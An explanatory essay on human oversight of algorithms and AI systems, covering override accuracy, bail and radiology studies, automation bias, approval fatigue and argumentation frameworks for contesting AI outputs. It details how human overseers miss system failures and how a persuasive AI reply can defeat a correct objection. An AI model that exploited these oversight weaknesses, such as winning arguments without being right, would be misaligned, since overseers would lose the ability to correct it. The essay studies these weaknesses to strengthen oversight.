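A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema. The encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl* puts the probability at 90 per cent in its version of the example. An observer knows that the man has just broken his leg, which the formula doesn't take into account, so she should override the formula and predict that he will stay at home.

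The 90 per cent rate comes from people who resemble this man in the respects the formula measures. Hardly any of them had a fresh fracture, so the rate is a poor guide to someone who has one, and the broken leg therefore undercuts the prediction. It also rebuts the prediction, because it is direct evidence that he will stay at home. It meets Lange's condition of novel evidence too, and anyone who doubts the observer can check the plaster cast.

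Few exceptions are as strong as a broken leg. The formula puts the odds of the man's going at 9 to 1, so an override is more likely to be right than wrong only if the observer's fact is more than nine times as common among men who stay at home as among men who go. A broken leg easily meets that test. But if the man just looks tired, and looking tired is twice as common among men who stay at home as among men who go, the odds of his going are still 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82 per cent, and the observer should keep the formula's prediction.

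Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl thought that experts often override formulas too readily. CogSci Summaries, a collection of notes on cognitive science papers, quotes their conclusion: "When operating freely, clinicians apparently identify too many 'exceptions'". Suppose a formula predicts that all of 100 men will go to the cinema, and 90 of them do. The formula makes 10 mistakes. An observer who overrides it only for two men with broken legs, who stay home, makes 8. If she also overrides it for ten men who look tired, and nine of those go anyway, she makes 16 mistakes, six more than the formula alone, despite being right about the men with broken legs.

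This conclusion rests on a long series of comparisons between clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the evidence by judgement, and statistical prediction, in which a formula does. Many concern decisions about people's liberty, and *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) opens with the parole board in Pennsylvania. Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons in 1954, and the formula did at least as well as the experts every time. Bishop and Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, call this pattern the "Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling". They say that formulas given the same evidence as human experts are at least as reliable at problems of social prediction, and usually more reliable. One of their examples is a formula that accounts for 83 per cent of the variation in the auction prices of mature Bordeaux, and does better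 than expert tasters.

The rule applies only when the expert and the formula have the same evidence, and an observer who sees the broken leg has more. But a 1966 review included studies in which the experts also had interviews that the formula lacked, and it still found no evidence that the experts did better. An interview is where one would expect an expert to discover the equivalent of a broken leg. Perhaps the experts did discover some, but lost the benefit by finding too many other exceptions.

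### Counting both kinds of mistake

An overseer can accept a wrong output or reject a right one. Her override rate, the share of outputs she rejects, doesn't distinguish overrides that correct a mistake from those that create one.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 reports, each either "malignant" or "benign", and 950 are right. Two radiologists each check all 1,000 and override 60. The table compares their results with accepting every report and with overriding 60 at random.

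| | Wrong reports overridden | Wrong reports accepted | Right reports overridden | Right reports accepted | Mistakes at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 50 | 0 | 950 | 50 |
| First radiologist | 40 | 10 | 20 | 930 | 30 |
| Second radiologist | 10 | 40 | 50 | 900 | 90 |
| 60 overrides at random | 3 | 47 | 57 | 893 | 104 |

The mistakes left after review are the wrong reports that were accepted plus the right reports that were overridden. Both radiologists override 6 per cent of reports, but the first removes 20 mistakes and the second adds 40. The second radiologist has some skill, since 17 per cent of the reports she overrides are wrong and chance would give 5 per cent. But overrides reduce the number of mistakes only when more than half of the overridden outputs are wrong.

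This rule treats every mistake as equally bad. If missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as ordering an unnecessary scan, overriding a "benign" report to order another scan is worthwhile whenever the chance that the report is wrong exceeds 1 in 21. A hospital should therefore count overrides of "benign" and "malignant" reports separately, and could reasonably accept a much lower success rate for overrides of "benign" reports.

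The counts also require checking whether both accepted and overridden reports were correct. If a hospital performs biopsies only when a doctor objects, it will never find the cancers that the system and the doctor both missed.

### Judges who depart from a bail recommendation

Bail judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, and many see an algorithm's recommendation first. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, who handled 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. The law there allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning failure to appear in court or arrest for a new crime. The algorithm adds up points for facts such as age and earlier convictions, converts the total into a score from 1 to 6, and recommends detention for defendants who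 score 6 for the risk of a new arrest.

The judges overrode 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain and 12 per cent of the recommendations to release, or 18 per cent overall. Some may have been more lenient or stricter than the algorithm's designers. To separate leniency from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the 80 per cent with the lowest scores had been released instead.

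Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges roughly at random within each shift, so the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and the behaviour of those defendants showed how risky the whole group was. Where no judge released everyone, the researchers extrapolated the trend across judges to a release rate of 100 per cent.

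An estimated 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. An estimated 69 per cent did worse than a lottery that released the same share of defendants, but this figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. Among the defendants whom the judges released, 15.9 per cent committed misconduct. If the judges had released everybody, the estimated rate would have been 14.7 per cent, give or take a point, so there is little sign that they were detaining the riskier people.

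Concern for other goals, such as preventing violent crime or racial fairness, doesn't seem to account for the judges' poor results. The researchers tried several definitions of misconduct, including one weighted by the social cost of each offence, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm hardly changed. About a third of the judges produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm, but more accurate judges also tended to be fairer, so a trade-off between accuracy and fairness doesn't explain the results.

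The remaining 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. This doesn't seem to be luck, because a judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise. The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and the defendants in those cases looked similar on paper. Years of experience made no detectable difference. Former police officers were less likely to be in the better group.

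The better judges seem to differ from the weaker ones in their use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. Court records showed that the weaker judges put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little on the aggravating factors that court staff had noted, which predict a good deal. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, because they can't identify individual judges' skill precisely and nobody has yet trained weaker judges to copy the stronger ones.

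The peer-reviewed version, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), repeats the main findings. A follow-up paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), examines judges facing competitive elections. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and afterwards they returned to their usual rate. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed. Public scrutiny changed how often the judges overrode the algorithm, but it did not improve their decisions about when to override it.

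Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to the defendant. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without explicit algorithmic recommendations. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30 to 40 per cent. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, notes that this happened even when the predicted risk stayed the same. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the personal consequences of a decision for the judge. For instance, a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice might expect less blame if the release goes badly. A low override rate may therefore reflect judges' concern for their careers more than their confidence in the system.

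Findings from other fields are similar, with some exceptions. Angelova and colleagues cite research showing that hiring managers who more frequently overrode a test hired worse employees, and that most departures from the guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But they also cite a finding that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

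### People and AI systems together

The bail study covers one city and one simple algorithm. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.23).

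People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In over 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, so the losses when the AI was better mean that people rejected right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

In one experiment, an AI system detected fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy, people alone managed 55 per cent, and people with the AI managed 69 per cent. With photographs of birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, and together they reached 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, this is bad news for oversight of the most capable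 systems. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) remark in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that organisations often install an AI system to overcome the failings of human experts and then appoint those same experts to oversee it.

These experiments mostly predate generative AI, and the loss may have changed over time. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they counted only studies from 2022 and 2023. In a larger update, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35), which suggests that newer systems have not solved the problem.

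The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage, and they say their agents may have missed studies or misread statistics. Still, two largely separate bodies of research now suggest the same conclusion.

Average accuracy alone is not enough to decide whether AI systems should run without overseers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three increasingly demanding things that people might do: take over when the system fails, detect its errors, and achieve synergy, meaning better results than either side could get alone. Average accuracy measures synergy. An overseer who adds a few small mistakes could still be worth having if she reliably stops a rare disaster, but experiments that count every mistake equally won't show this benefit.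 We would still need to know whether she would notice the disaster.

### Failing to see that the system is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and discount evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. Both involve accepting a wrong output, if a missing prompt counts as one.

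People had trouble overruling wrong computer advice before today's systems existed. According to *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020), experienced doctors in earlier studies of mammograms failed to do so in 33 to 48 per cent of cases.

A more recent experiment by Dratsch and colleagues produced larger effects. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for suspicion of cancer after seeing what they believed was an AI system's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent, so even they misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

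Wrong AI advice impairs people's judgment to varying degrees. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with radiologists in training, found that they classified 109 of 150 breast images correctly when the AI's estimate was sound and 93 of 150 when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was clearer when they decided what to do next, with 126 correct decisions when the estimate was sound and 101 when it was wrong. Most of the decline came from first-stage trainees, while advanced trainees performed about equally well in both cases.

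AI assistance can also raise people's accuracy without improving their ability to catch the AI's errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, the kind an organisation might pass to a person. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model had got right. The gain was only 5.3 points on the questions it had got wrong, too small to distinguish from chance.

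In all these experiments the system made scattered mistakes. A randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 tested what happens when a system breaks down. Neely (2026), in the commentary *A human in the loop is not a control*, reports that 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered from 90 per cent to 60, then 50, then zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 per cent. Only six physicians (12.5 per cent) volunteered that the system had got worse, and 37.5 per cent said so when the researchers asked directly.

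If zero reliability in the last block means that every output was wrong, then every correct answer was an override, and the physicians must have overridden at least 58 per cent of the outputs. A hospital monitoring the override rate would see this as vigorous, even excessive, oversight, although the correct rate was 100 per cent. Oddly, the physicians rarely said that the system had deteriorated even though they disagreed with it so often, perhaps because they judged each recording separately and kept no tally.

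Neely reports that one group of physicians formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and it is a popular remedy because people are more likely to agree with a verdict they hear first. It didn't improve performance in the final block, where that group scored 52 per cent, against 65 per cent for the physicians who saw the AI's answer first. The trial was small, so the difference is weak evidence that forming a view first does harm, but it doesn't support the remedy. A hospital may still want physicians to record a first opinion, because an opinion formed without the system's verdict is more informative to a third person who has to compare the two.

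The trial tested one skill in a laboratory, 38 per cent of the participants were still in training, and few real systems fail as abruptly as the one in the trial. Neely reports that the researchers call the evidence initial. But a slower failure might well be harder to notice, and participants in an experiment have more reason than most people to be on guard.

### What improves an overseer's judgement

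The best-supported explanation for successful overrides is that the person has information the system lacks. This explains the broken-leg case and probably the success of the better bail judges. Angelova and colleagues also cite a study in which algorithmic predictions improved radiologists' decisions only when contextual information came with them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a mathematical model with compatible results. In the model, people add most when their information overlaps little with the AI's. When it overlaps a lot, they tend to treat the AI's verdict as independent confirmation of what they already thought, and so become too confident.

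But the weaker judges had the same reports as the better ones. An overseer also needs to know how much each extra fact predicts, which is hard to learn without feedback. A judge who detains a harmless defendant never learns that the defendant was harmless. A radiologist who overrides a report can learn whether she was right, provided somebody sends her the biopsy result. A hospital could also give her a version of the table above for her own overrides. This seems an obvious thing to try, but the evidence for it is indirect.

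Neely proposes adding known errors to the work and measuring how many the reviewers catch. This would expose reviewers who approve everything but not those who reject too much, so the sample should also include outputs known to be right. The planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, because a higher rate, such as the 12 wrong suggestions in 40 in the mammogram experiment, could make reviewers more watchful than usual.

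Telling people that a system makes mistakes has mixed results. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 students classified invented tissue samples with an AI's help, and a warning about error made them less likely to adopt the AI's bias. However, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. People can't tell from a general warning which outputs to doubt. Training them with examples of cases in which the system fails might help more.

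In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI explanations made no significant difference, but in their 2026 update they found that people gained more from AI when it gave explanations. The newer finding compares different experiments, which may have differed in other ways too. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, and that people defer more when an output is harder to check. The most useful explanation is probably one that makes checking easier, such as a mark on the part of an image that the reader should examine.

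Time also matters. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), subject experts had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check everything and found it ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the system was weak and to concentrate on borderline grades. The experts said they needed, among other things, a clear role and colleagues to consult. The workshops didn't test whether meeting any of these needs made them more accurate.

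An organisation can also give people a better task than approving complete answers. The 2026 update found better results where people and AI divided the work. Sterz and colleagues describe one way to do this, in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. A person then chooses from the set, unless it has only one answer, in which case the system decides. For certain tasks, this has produced more accurate decisions than letting people choose from every possible answer.

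Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective only if she has the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions (which boredom or fatigue can take away), and the intention to do the job properly. The heart-sound physicians could reject any output and presumably wanted to be right, but they didn't know that the system had failed, and telling them to be more careful wouldn't have given them that knowledge.

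Gaube and colleagues recommend several layers of oversight, in which one person checks individual outputs as they arrive and another watches the system's performance over days or weeks. A safety officer who saw 48 physicians suddenly disagreeing with the same system could suspect a breakdown, even if most of the physicians had blamed the individual recording. Gaube and colleagues offer this as a framework and say that research has yet to show how to make such arrangements effective.

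### Losing the skill that oversight needs

Even a good overseer may get worse at judging when to override. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is to take over. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to AI agents, which carry out many steps on a user's behalf and occasionally stop to ask permission. Users who receive these requests all day develop approval fatigue and stop reading what they approve. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

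Mitchell and colleagues claim that overseeing AI makes people worse overseers, because prolonged use of AI erodes the critical thinking and subject knowledge that checking requires. They also warn that developers may train the next system on approvals from people who had stopped paying attention, creating a feedback loop. Their position paper draws on research of varying strength, from decades of work on automation to early studies of brain activity during essay writing. The concern about losing skills through lack of practice is well founded, but it is much less clear how quickly a radiologist or a programmer loses the ability to catch an AI system's errors.

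Their remedies include pauses at important decisions, rotating people between tasks, teaching them to recognise fatigue, and regular work that preserves their skills. A hospital could both preserve and measure radiologists' skills by having each of them read some scans without the system every year. If a radiologist was 80 per cent accurate to begin with, 100 unaided scans with known diagnoses would almost certainly reveal a fall to 60 per cent. The same test would often not reveal a fall to 75 per cent, because chance alone shifts the score by about four points either way.

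## Hearing the system's reply and working out which arguments survive

When an overseer objects to a conversational system's conclusion, the system will usually reply. The reply may defeat her objection, but she may be able to answer it, and after a few rounds it can be hard to tell whether the original conclusion still stands. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published a way to work this out using only information about which arguments attack which.

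### Computing which arguments survive

Dung's argumentation framework is a pair (Args, Att), where Args is a finite set of arguments and Att is a set of ordered pairs of those arguments. The pair (x, y) means that x attacks y. The framework leaves out the content of the arguments and who put them forward, so it applies to very different disputes. *ArgRE* (2026), for example, uses it to settle conflicts over what a piece of software should do.

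Suppose the system reports a malignant nodule, and the discussion produces three arguments:

- A: The scan shows a ragged nodule, so the nodule is malignant.
- B: The scanner was miscalibrated this morning, so the scan is no guide to the nodule's outline.
- C: The maintenance log shows that a technician recalibrated the scanner before this scan.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. The most cautious of Dung's methods accepts a set of arguments called the grounded extension, which anyone can compute by hand:

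1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept any argument whose attackers are all among the rejected ones.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Nothing attacks C, so the overseer accepts it. C attacks B, so she rejects B. Only B attacked A, so she accepts A. The grounded extension is {A, C}, and the report of malignancy stands.

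In Dung's notation, a set S defends an argument if, for each attacker of that argument, some member of S attacks the attacker. F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. Applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set, gives F(∅) = {C}, F({C}) = {A, C}, and F({A, C}) = {A, C} again. The grounded extension is the smallest set that F leaves unchanged, which here is {A, C}.

C is a defeater-defeater, and logicians call A's recovery "reinstatement." C removes the reason to distrust the existing evidence of cancer, but adds no new evidence.

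Now a technician points out that the log's clock was wrong that week, so nobody can tell from the log whether the recalibration came before the scan. This argument, D, attacks C, and nothing attacks D. The overseer accepts D, rejects C, accepts B and rejects A, so the grounded extension is {B, D}. The clock error is enough to defeat the report about the lung, but it doesn't show that the nodule is benign.

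Dung's method treats each attack as either succeeding or failing completely, which is cruder than using the probabilities an overseer may have. Suppose the log makes it only 90 per cent likely that the recalibration came in time. If the prior odds of malignancy are even, and the system is right 95 per cent of the time on sound scans but no better than chance on faulty ones, the probability of malignancy is 90.5 per cent. Dung's method restores A completely and leaves out the remaining doubt.

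It also covers only the arguments people have raised. Before the technician mentioned the clock, {A, C} was the right answer for the arguments raised by then. The overseer should keep the list so she can recompute the answer when someone adds an argument.

### When two arguments only contradict each other

Suppose the system argues from the image that the nodule is malignant, the radiologist argues from the same image that it is benign, and neither offers another argument. The two arguments attack each other, so step 1 accepts neither. Step 2 then has nothing to reject, and the procedure stops. The grounded extension is empty, and the overseer should suspend judgement. Pollock's principle of collective defeat gives the same result.

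An outside argument can break the tie. If a colleague shows that the radiologist had the wrong patient's image on her screen, his argument attacks hers and nothing attacks his. The overseer then accepts the colleague's argument, rejects the radiologist's and accepts the system's.

Dung also defined bolder methods. A preferred extension is a set of arguments that don't attack one another and that together defend every member of the set, and it can't be enlarged without breaking one of those conditions. The tie has two preferred extensions, one containing only the system's argument and the other only the radiologist's. A credulous reasoner accepts any argument that appears in at least one of them, so an overseer who reasoned this way could believe whichever side she liked.

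But the grounded extension can be too cautious. Suppose one doctor argues that the nodule is a cancer that began in the lung, and another argues that it is a cancer that spread from the patient's bowel. Their arguments attack each other, so the grounded extension contains neither and doesn't support the conclusion that the nodule is malignant, even though both doctors think it is. A sceptical reasoner who accepts whatever follows in every preferred extension would also conclude that it is malignant. That seems right here, unless the dispute itself is a reason to think that neither doctor can read the scan.

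### Which attacks succeed

Dung's framework takes the attacks as given. A more detailed framework called ASPIC+, which Henry Prakken set out in 2010, builds each argument from premises and rules and then works out where others can attack it. Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026), in *ArgGYM*, use it to test language models, the best of which completed 82 per cent of their tasks. As they explain, ASPIC+ has strict rules, which work like deductions, and defeasible rules, which have exceptions. It allows three kinds of attack:

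- *Undermining* attacks a premise. The system says that the nodule is 11 mm wide, and the overseer says that it is 7 mm.
- *Rebutting* attacks a conclusion that someone reached by a defeasible rule. The system concludes "malignant" from the ragged edge, and the overseer concludes "benign" from a negative biopsy.
- *Undercutting* attacks the use of a defeasible rule. The overseer says that ragged edges are no sign of cancer on a miscalibrated scanner.

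A defeat is an attack that succeeds. Whether an undermining or rebutting attack succeeds depends on preferences, which rank premises and rules by strength. Either kind fails if the attacking argument is weaker than its target. Suppose a hospital ranks the system's readings above visitors' opinions. If a visitor says that the nodule looks harmless, his argument rebuts the report but doesn't defeat it, while the report defeats his argument.

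Preferences can't block an undercutting attack. A ranking sets how strong a rule is when it applies, while an undercutting argument is a reason to think the rule doesn't apply in this case. If the same visitor points out that the scanner's fault light has been on all morning, his objection counts however low the hospital ranks his opinion of nodules. Someone could still attack his argument, for example by showing that the light is for the printer.

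This makes undercutting powerful and easy to abuse. If a vague suspicion about the scanner counted as an argument, it would defeat even the best-supported report in the hospital, however highly that report was ranked. People who use ASPIC+ therefore need a standard for admitting arguments.

Even when everyone agrees on the ranking of individual rules, they may disagree about how to rank whole arguments. Suppose the system's argument uses two rules and the radiologist's uses one:

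- r1: The images from this old scanner usually show a nodule's true outline.
- r2: Nodules with a ragged outline are usually malignant.
- r3: Nodules that have not grown in two years are usually benign.

Everyone accepts the premises and agrees that r2 is the strongest rule, followed by r3 and then r1. Under the *last-link* principle, an argument is as strong as its final defeasible rule. The system's argument ends with r2 and the radiologist's with r3, so the system wins. The *weakest-link* principle considers all the rules in each argument. Under the "elitist" method of comparing sets, an argument is weaker if one of its rules is weaker than every rule on the other side. The system's argument also uses r1, which is weaker than r3, so the radiologist wins.

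Under another comparison, called "democratic", an argument is weaker if each of its rules is weaker than some rule on the other side. With this version of weakest-link, the system wins again, because r3 is weaker than r2. For a scan, the elitist version of weakest-link seems the most sensible of the three, because a strong rule about ragged outlines can't make up for an outline in the image that may be wrong.

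### Who sets the preferences and who has to prove what

Whoever chooses the ranking can decide the dispute before it starts. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, Giovannelli and Kent (2026) had language models debate questions on which a better argument can in principle defeat any position. Another model adjudicated, using a system of logic and a system of ethics that the researchers could change. They report that the adjudicator's values determined the overall course of the debates. They also warn that giving a value system no weight doesn't completely remove its influence, because models acquire implicit values in training.

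So neither a system under challenge nor an overseer who is losing the argument should choose the preferences. The hospital could set them in advance from measured error rates. It could also allow a different ranking where the evidence supports one, for example for nodules near the chest wall if radiologists read those better than the system does.

The burden of proof is a separate matter, which determines who must produce evidence and who loses if nobody does. An overseer who relies on B has to support it, for example with a failed test, just as the employee Olga Monge had to prove her employer's malice. Once the overseer has done so, the report's defender must show that somebody fixed the scanner. The log entry is sufficient evidence of that until someone gives a reason to distrust its clock.

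The burden of proof also depends on the proposed action. Evenly balanced arguments are a good enough reason to repeat the scan, but not to remove part of a lung.

### Systems that an objection changes by rule

When someone objects to an ordinary chatbot's answer, the model writes a new one, but nothing guarantees that the objection affects the new answer in the right way. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) tried to provide such a guarantee in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*. In their systems, called ArgLLMs, a language model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each a base score from 0 to 1. The system then uses a fixed formula to compute the claim's final strength, and outputs "true" if it is above 0.5 and "false" otherwise.

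The formula first combines the strengths of the arguments on each side. If those strengths are v₁ to vₙ, the combined strength is 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ). Let s be the combined strength of the supporters, a that of the attackers and v the claim's base score. The final strength is v + (1 − v)(s − a) if the supporters are stronger, v − v(a − s) if the attackers are stronger, and v if they are equal.

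For example, the claim that a nodule is malignant might start with a neutral base score of 0.5. The nodule's ragged edge supports the claim with a strength of 0.9, and the fact that it hasn't grown attacks the claim with a strength of 0.6. The claim's final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.65, so the system outputs "true".

The overseer can contest this by changing a score or adding an argument. Freedman and colleagues prove that, under their formula, adding or strengthening an argument against the claim never raises the claim's final strength, and adding or strengthening one in its favour never lowers it. The change may have no effect, for instance if the final strength is already 0 or 1, but a different formula guarantees that the final strength changes. In one of their examples, a system wrongly classified a claim as false. A user noticed a fallacy in the main argument against the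 claim and lowered that argument's score from 0.9 to 0.5, which changed the output to "true".

The guarantee reduces accuracy slightly with some models and more with others. On 500 medical claims, GPT-4o was right 83 per cent of the time with the best ArgLLM setting and 85 per cent with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 57 and 67 per cent. These are old models, and Freedman and colleagues didn't test whether real users make the outputs better or worse. Dejl, Gorur and Toni (*ArgLLM-App*, 2026) have since put a version online, where anyone can inspect and contest the arguments.

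The guarantee concerns the direction of the change, so a bad objection also moves the output the way the objector wants. In the scan example, one more attacking argument with a strength of 0.6 lowers the claim to 0.53, and a third lowers it to 0.48, which turns "true" into "false". The formula has no test for whether the three arguments are different, so an overseer could overturn the report by making the same point in three wordings.

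It also matters where she attaches an objection. A scanner fault should attack the argument from the ragged edge rather than the claim itself, because a fault is not evidence that the nodule is benign. If the ragged edge is the only argument about the claim and a fault with a strength of 0.95 attacks it, the edge's strength falls from 0.9 to 0.045 and the claim's falls to about 0.52. That is close to the neutral score of 0.5, which is appropriate, but the system still outputs "true". If the fault had a strength of 1, the claim would score exactly 0.5 and the system would output "false". An overseer who wants to know when to suspend judgement needs to see the score, or the system needs a third output for scores near the middle.

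ARGUS, a system by Xiao and Li (2026), revises a model's explanation of its own answer to keep it consistent with new evidence. As Deveci and colleagues describe it, ARGUS represents the explanation as a Dung-style framework. When new evidence means that an argument should have a different status, ARGUS computes the smallest repair that gives the argument that status. If the clock's unreliability means that A should no longer stand, the repair might be to add D's attack on C. However, the smallest repair may not be the correct one, and somebody still has to decide whether the new status is right, because a successful repair doesn't show that it is.

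### Why the system should not be the referee

In *Arguing with AI*, Diakopoulos (2026) maintains that AI systems can't and shouldn't judge challenges to their own decisions. He describes an ideal challenge in six steps. Someone discovers a harmful decision, may ask for an explanation, considers whether to challenge the decision, and argues for a change. The system may then offer a justification, and finally somebody adjudicates.

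An explanation gives the facts behind a decision, while a justification gives reasons for thinking it acceptable. In Diakopoulos's example, a bank's system refuses a loan because the applicant's debts are too high for her income. The justification is that lending to her would break the bank's policy on responsible lending. She can dispute the explanation by showing that the bank has the wrong figures, or the justification by appealing to a rule on fair lending that should take priority over the policy. More data on her income won't settle the second challenge, because it is partly about which rule should prevail.

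One reason to agree with Diakopoulos about factual challenges is that the fault that produced a wrong output may also make the system misjudge an objection to it. A system that mistakes rib shadows for tumours may well reject the objection "that is a rib" for the same reason. ArgLLMs have the same problem if the model that wrote the arguments also scores the overseer's objections, because the formula then guarantees only that her objection is weighted according to the model's own score.

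Challenges about norms also raise a question of authority. The bank's system may be able to identify the fairer of two policies, but this doesn't entitle it to choose between them for the bank or the applicant. Diakopoulos cites Veluwenkamp and Buijsman, who argue that human operators can contest an output only if they have access to the reasons meant to justify it and the authority to act on them. He also stresses that real disputes are less tidy than his six steps. Research on dozens of cases found that operators sometimes withhold information, deny responsibility or delay.

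A different AI system could still help the referee by checking a log or pointing out a gap in an argument. It is a better check if its mistakes are independent of the first system's, but a copy of the same model is likely to make many of the same mistakes.

### When the overseer cannot answer the reply

Suppose the overseer objects that the scanner was faulty, and the system replies with four fluent paragraphs about noise spectra and edge reconstruction in which she can't find a mistake. If she computes the grounded extension from the arguments given so far, it excludes her objection, because no argument attacks the reply. But the reply may be unattacked only because she couldn't think of a good answer to it.

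If the overseer loses the exchange, that is evidence that the system is right only to the extent that she loses more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose she fails to answer 95 per cent of its replies when it is right and 90 per cent when it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, so if the chances were even before the exchange, her losing raises the probability that the system is right only to 51 per cent. If she failed to answer just 30 per cent of its replies when it was wrong, her losing would raise the probability to 76 per cent. A hospital could measure both rates by having the system defend some conclusions that a biopsy has already shown to be false.

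AI systems can probably win many arguments without being right. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The study is a preprint, and donating differs from judging a scan, because an overseer can check that judgement against other evidence. Still, if a system can out-argue champion debaters, a radiologist shouldn't treat her failure to refute it as a sign that it is correct.

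People don't always give in to a machine that disagrees with them. According to Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?*, researchers at the University of Michigan gave 482 American adults a personal dilemma, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. When a chatbot agreed with their reasoning, they became more confident in their choice. When it challenged their reasoning, their confidence didn't fall significantly, and they saw the chatbot as more machine-like. The dilemmas had no right answer, so ignoring the chatbot wasn't necessarily a mistake. But an overseer could dismiss a sound reply about a scanner for equally poor reasons, so she can't judge a reply by her own resistance to it or by its fluency.

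She should judge the reply more by whether it contains something she or someone else can check than by whether she feels persuaded. If the system says a test pattern in the corner of the image came out correctly, she can look at the pattern or ask a medical physicist to. If the pattern is correct, she should withdraw her objection, even if she found the rest of the reply irritating. If nobody can check any of the reply in time, the scanner fault still gives her good reason not to rely on the image.

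When she writes up the case, she should also say whether the reply convinced her or she just couldn't answer it, so that a later reader knows whether to look for an answer.

### Debate between systems

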